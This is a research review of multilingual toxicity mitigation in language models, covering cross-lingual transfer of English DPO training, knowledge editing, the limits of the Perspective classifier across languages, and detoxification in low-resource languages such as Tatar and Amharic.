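Training in English reduced toxicity much more in some languages than in others. In mGPT, EMT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and German.

Li and colleagues could partly predict these differences from how similarly mGPT represents English and the other language. They took 200 toxic English prompts with translations and tested how often they could identify the original from the model's representation of its translation. The accuracy of this matching correlated with the percentage fall in EMT at r = 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

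Similarity to English may not explain the correlation, because the four languages that benefited least also had the least text in mGPT's training data. A model trained on little text in a language may represent it poorly, however closely the language is related to English. Czech benefited little even though it uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad language family as English.

A later study points more towards the amount of training text. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández applied DPO to newer models, using the same English preference data and toxic prompts. For most of these models, languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, benefited more from English training, with moderate correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in absolute value. Similarity of sentence representations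 predicted transfer only for Google's Gemma 2 9B and its base version, although Neplenbroek and colleagues measured similarity differently from Li and colleagues.

The amount of web text in a language did not predict transfer for the two Aya models. That may be because their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, so the mix of languages in their training data differs from the mix on the web.

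Transfer to Dutch evidently depends on the base model and not just on the language. With the same preference data and prompts, Dutch was among the languages that benefited most in mGPT but benefited little on average in the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested.

### Civil examples are not enough

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained four models on 95,000 non-toxic English comments, and toxicity in other languages went up. It also went up when they trained on only the preferred continuations from the DPO data, whereas DPO on the full pairs reduced toxicity in every model. The choice of texts alone therefore can't explain the increase.

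DPO adds the toxic half of each pair, from which the model learns what to avoid. Most of DExperts' effect in the English experiments likewise came from the anti-expert.

The generated text suggests why toxicity rose. Before fine-tuning, the models often continued a toxic prompt harmlessly by treating it as part of a quotation or a newspaper headline. The DPO-trained models still did this. The models trained only to imitate more often repeated the abuse or added new slurs. They had all been trained earlier to follow instructions, and the new training may have undone some of that.

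### The cost to other languages

Even when mitigation transfers to other languages, it can make a model write worse in them. After DPO in English, Meta's Llama 3.1 more often answered non-English prompts in the wrong language. In one example, it continued a German prompt with nontoxic text that was not in German. The two Aya models stayed in the right language but became less fluent. DPO reduced toxicity most in these three models.

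Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only continuations in the language of the prompt, so the switch to another language does not explain the lower toxicity scores. Switching would still be a serious fault for anyone using the model in German. The researchers recommend mitigating toxicity in each language directly, especially in languages with little training text.

Li and colleagues found less damage when they tested knowledge and reasoning. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, scored about the same before and after DPO on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. The two results are compatible because a model can choose the right answer without writing fluently in the language.

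### Knowledge editing and harmful requests

Transfer was much weaker for knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to correct a particular response instead of training the model on a large dataset. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested two editing methods on six models. They edited the models in English, then posed the same harmful requests in eight other languages. Most edits did not carry over. The main exception was Alibaba's Qwen2-7B when edited with DINM, which locates the parts of the model where safe and unsafe inputs produce different internal states.

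Some of the apparent successes in English were also false, because a safety classifier labelled repetitive answers as harmless. After strong DINM edits, several models answered almost every request by repeating the same word or phrase. Of the models tested this way, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Dong and colleagues therefore counted repetitive answers as failures in their multilingual tests.

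These results contradict the success of DPO less directly than they might seem to, because Dong and colleagues measured safety rather than toxicity. A polite, helpful answer to a request such as how to hack a cash machine would be unsafe but not toxic. Li and colleagues, who found that training against toxicity transfers well between languages, noted that earlier research had found poor transfer when models were trained to refuse malicious instructions. Editing was also unreliable when Dong and colleagues edited and tested a model in the same language, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, so part of the problem was the editing itself.

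Dan and colleagues fairly describe the transfer of safety measures between languages as unreliable overall, but results vary greatly by method. DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text reduced average toxicity across languages in every model that the two DPO studies tested, while imitation of civil text and most knowledge edits failed. How much translated data would add to DPO is still an open practical question. Neither Li and colleagues nor Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on translated pairs, so their results don't show whether doing so would help the languages where English training reduces toxicity least, or prevent the loss of fluency.

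## How toxicity was scored, and why low-resource languages were left out

"From One to Many" tested no low-resource languages, so its case for using translation in them is an extrapolation. Translated comments would be most valuable in these languages, which have the fewest labelled comments of their own. However, the extrapolation may not hold, because machine translation is usually worse in these languages and the base model was usually trained on less text in them.

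Low-resource languages were left out mainly because Perspective, the toxicity classifier, covered only 18 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The NLLB translation models cover 202 languages, so Pozzobon and colleagues could have translated comments into many others and steered mGPT with them, but Perspective could not have scored the results.

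### The same sentence in different languages

Even among the supported languages, a score of 0.6 in one does not mean the same as 0.6 in another. To check this, Pozzobon and colleagues took 50 clearly hateful English sentences, translated them with Google Translate into Arabic, German, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, and scored every version. They checked the Portuguese translations by hand, and 34 of the 50 scored higher than the English originals. German and Portuguese had the highest averages.

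The same sentence could score higher or lower in Portuguese than in English. A sentence describing being LGBTQ as worse than death scored 0.52 in English and 0.79 in Portuguese, while a call to get rid of all Hindus scored 0.74 in English and 0.28 in Portuguese. No simple correction, such as subtracting 0.1 from every Portuguese score, would make the two languages comparable.

One possible cause is that Perspective was several classifiers. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, report that Perspective used single-language models for German and Portuguese, the two languages that stood out in the test, alongside a shared multilingual model.

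Perspective's toxicity scores for harmless text also vary by language. *Aya Model* (2024) translated non-toxic English prompts into other languages and scored the translations. Perspective rated about 5% more of the prompts as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages.

Perspective has also missed severe abuse in Hindi. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. One word is weak evidence, and Jigsaw may have fixed the problem before 2024. Still, the two findings suggest that Perspective can overestimate the toxicity of harmless Hindi and underestimate that of abusive Hindi.

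### What relative EMT can and cannot correct

Relative EMT expresses each change as a share of the base model's score in the same language, which corrects for different starting levels. If Perspective scored every Hindi text at exactly half its English equivalent, the EMT would be halved both before and after mitigation, and the percentage reduction would stay the same.

Other distortions do not cancel out. Suppose a method lowers EMT from 0.60 to 0.30, a 50% reduction. If the classifier adds 0.20 to every score in some language, the measured scores fall from 0.80 to 0.50, a reduction of only 38%.

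A classifier that misses some insults can make mitigation look more effective than it is. Suppose the worst continuation of every prompt should score 0.9, but the classifier detects the insults in only half of them and scores the rest 0.1. The measured EMT is 0.50. If steering removes all the insults the classifier detects and none of the others, the measured EMT falls to 0.10, an 80% reduction. The true EMT falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a 44% reduction.

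With parallel translated comments, Goodtriever reduced expected maximum toxicity (EMT) by an average of 31% in the mid-resource languages and 43% in the high-resource ones. Errors in Perspective's toxicity scores could account for some of that gap, but their size and direction are unknown.

The scale is also a problem within a single language. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's score does not correspond to how severe or common toxicity is, or to how many annotators would agree that a text is toxic. A 38% reduction in EMT is therefore a reduction in a classifier's score and does not necessarily mean 38% less abuse.

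### Prompts about American identities

The prompts also limit the results. HolisticBias has about 600 descriptive terms covering 13 demographic categories, such as nationality and ability. It combines these terms with sentence templates to produce more than 450,000 English sentences, such as "I think anti-vaccine guys are the best" and "How do you feel about men with union jobs?"

Pozzobon and colleagues chose these templates to keep the content the same across languages and make it easy for other researchers to add more languages. They acknowledge that some prompts contain US-centred terms, may be culturally insensitive or are unlikely to occur in real life, and they leave a fairer, cross-cultural set to future work. Machine-translated questions about American union members are a poor test of what mGPT writes when a Korean or Hindi speaker raises a locally sensitive subject.

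Perspective is also poorly suited to scoring responses to prompts about identity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Continuations of HolisticBias prompts probably often mention the group in the prompt. If Perspective still overrated the toxicity of such mentions in 2024, a method could lower EMT by steering the model away from mentioning the group, without making the text less abusive. Both methods could learn to do this, since many toxic comments attack groups by name. Dan and colleagues list the suppression of legitimate expression about identity among the field's unsolved problems.

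Human readers could have detected this, but the study reports no human ratings. Such ratings would have been especially useful because, in the original English tests of DExperts, human judges saw a much smaller improvement than the classifier scores suggested. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that measuring toxicity precisely in several languages is extremely difficult.

### Retraining and shared labels

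Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and concluded that researchers had relied on it for more than it could support. Among other things, they criticised Jigsaw for retraining the classifier without version numbers or a public record of changes. When the team behind Goodtriever rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks.

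This drift doesn't undermine comparisons within the 2024 study, provided that Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the outputs at about the same time.

Another complaint is circularity. Researchers have used Perspective both to label training data and to score the models trained on those labels, so a model that copies Perspective's mistakes scores well. The helper models in DExperts were trained on comments labelled by human annotators, so Hartmann and colleagues are not quite right to cite it as an example. The 2024 study also used human labels.

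Jigsaw published the labelled comments in both the English and non-English sets, and Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity datasets usually follow the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Goodtriever and DExperts therefore learned something close to Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity, and Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, then scored their output. Annotators using a different definition might have found less improvement.

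### After Perspective closes

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the study with its original classifier, Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026, so only existing users can rerun the scoring before the closure. In early December there was no sign of an extension.

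The study's code and data are public, and anyone can still generate new continuations with mGPT. But they would have to use another classifier to score all the continuations, including those from the unsteered model, because the new scores couldn't be meaningfully compared with the published ones. If Goodtriever reduced EMT by 25% in such a rerun instead of 38%, it would be hard to tell whether the original result had failed to replicate or the new classifier used a different scale.

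Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that other classifiers could still be compared with it. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts. Researchers can run a replacement classifier on the same datasets and see where it disagrees with Perspective, but they can't use the archive to score newly generated text. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores.

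Detoxify, the best-known open classifier, would be a poor substitute. It covers seven languages, including the study's six high-resource languages, but not Arabic, Hindi or Korean. Its developers also trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, one of which supplied the study's in-language comments. That could bias a comparison between in-language and translated data.

### Prompts for more languages

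Better prompts already exist for many languages. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages. Professional translators adapted 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, replacing American references with local ones where they could. For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 prompts that contain no swear words, are hard to translate into English and could lead to text that offends a native speaker. In Thai, for instance, a neutral question about a monarch's role can lead to an answer that some readers would find offensive.

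Human annotators labelled the whole collection for eight kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is substantial, but people still often differ about such text. A list of toxic words caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts.

These labels apply to the texts in the collection, so researchers still need a way to score newly generated continuations. Li and colleagues, who tested English-only training, used 17 of the 28 languages because Perspective did not support the others.

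Large language models could score toxicity in the remaining languages, but the ten models that de Wynter and colleagues tested in May 2024 agreed poorly with people. They recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well but often missed bias and microaggressions. Today's models are far more capable and may do much better, though anyone using them should still check their scores against those of native speakers.

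PolygloToxicityPrompts is larger, with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Jain and colleagues took most of them from web pages, but toxic examples were scarce in nine languages, so they translated the rest, about 17%. Unlike HolisticBias, the collection consists largely of text that people actually wrote.

Jain and colleagues report that toxicity rises as a language's resources fall. They compared six multilingual models in three groups of languages, and all six had the highest average toxicity in the group with the fewest resources. For Aya-101, the average was 0.179 in the high-resource group, 0.203 in the middle group and 0.212 in the low-resource group. However, three of the four versions of BLOOMZ tested had lower scores in the middle group than in the high-resource group.

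This is weak evidence about low-resource languages. Jain and colleagues use "low-resource" only relative to the other languages in their collection, and they say they left out truly low-resource languages for lack of tools to detect toxicity in them. They also compare raw Perspective scores across languages, but Perspective can give translations of the same sentence scores that differ by much more than the 0.03 rise for Aya-101.

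### Translating the output before scoring it

One way around the lack of classifiers is to translate text into English and score the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on human-labelled text in 17 languages, including Amharic, Kannada and Telugu, and measured how reliably each system scored toxic texts above harmless ones. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best available original-language classifier that had not been trained on the same kind of text as the test data. In three of the seven languages that had a classifier trained on closely matching text, it beat that classifier too.

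The method's advantage was smaller in languages with less web text and worse translations, where it is most needed. In most low-resource languages, it still did better than asking Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, to judge the text.

Translating the output into English would let the same classifier score every language, which would remove one source of incomparable scores. But the training comments are also translated, so they would lack any insult that has no English equivalent, and steering would not learn to avoid it. If the translator then turned that insult into something mild, the English classifier would miss it too. Native speakers would need to rate at least a sample of the original output to catch such failures.

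### Rewriting toxic text in Tatar and Amharic

Some direct evidence on low-resource languages comes from text rewriting, in which a system turns a toxic sentence into a civil one with the same meaning. The results show whether translated training data can be useful in these languages, but not how well Goodtriever or DExperts would work, because those methods steer a model as it writes new text, with no original meaning to preserve.

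Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, built a system that rewrites toxic Tatar text to make it neutral. They first trained the translation model NLLB further on matching Russian and Tatar sentences, then used it to translate pairs of toxic and neutral Russian sentences into Tatar. They discarded translations whose meaning had changed too much and trained a rewriting model on the roughly 31,000 pairs in the training set. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines civility, preserved meaning and fluency, their system reached 0.695. The next best system scored 0.640, and human rewriters scored 0.825.

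Alimova and colleagues' lead over other systems may be inflated, because they chose each answer from 180 candidates using what appear to be the same toxicity classifier and similarity model that graded it. They also improved the translator for Tatar before using it, whereas the 2024 study used NLLB unmodified. Training on untranslated data from other languages, even a large Russian dataset, worked much worse than training on original Tatar examples.

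Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to rewrite toxic text in 15 languages. The model scored 0.798 in German but 0.446 in Amharic, where simply deleting words on a list scored 0.461. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites they examined were ungrammatical or meaningless, although the training data included 400 Amharic pairs written by people. Steering could fail in the same way, and a toxicity score alone might not reveal it, because meaningless text may contain no recognisable abuse.
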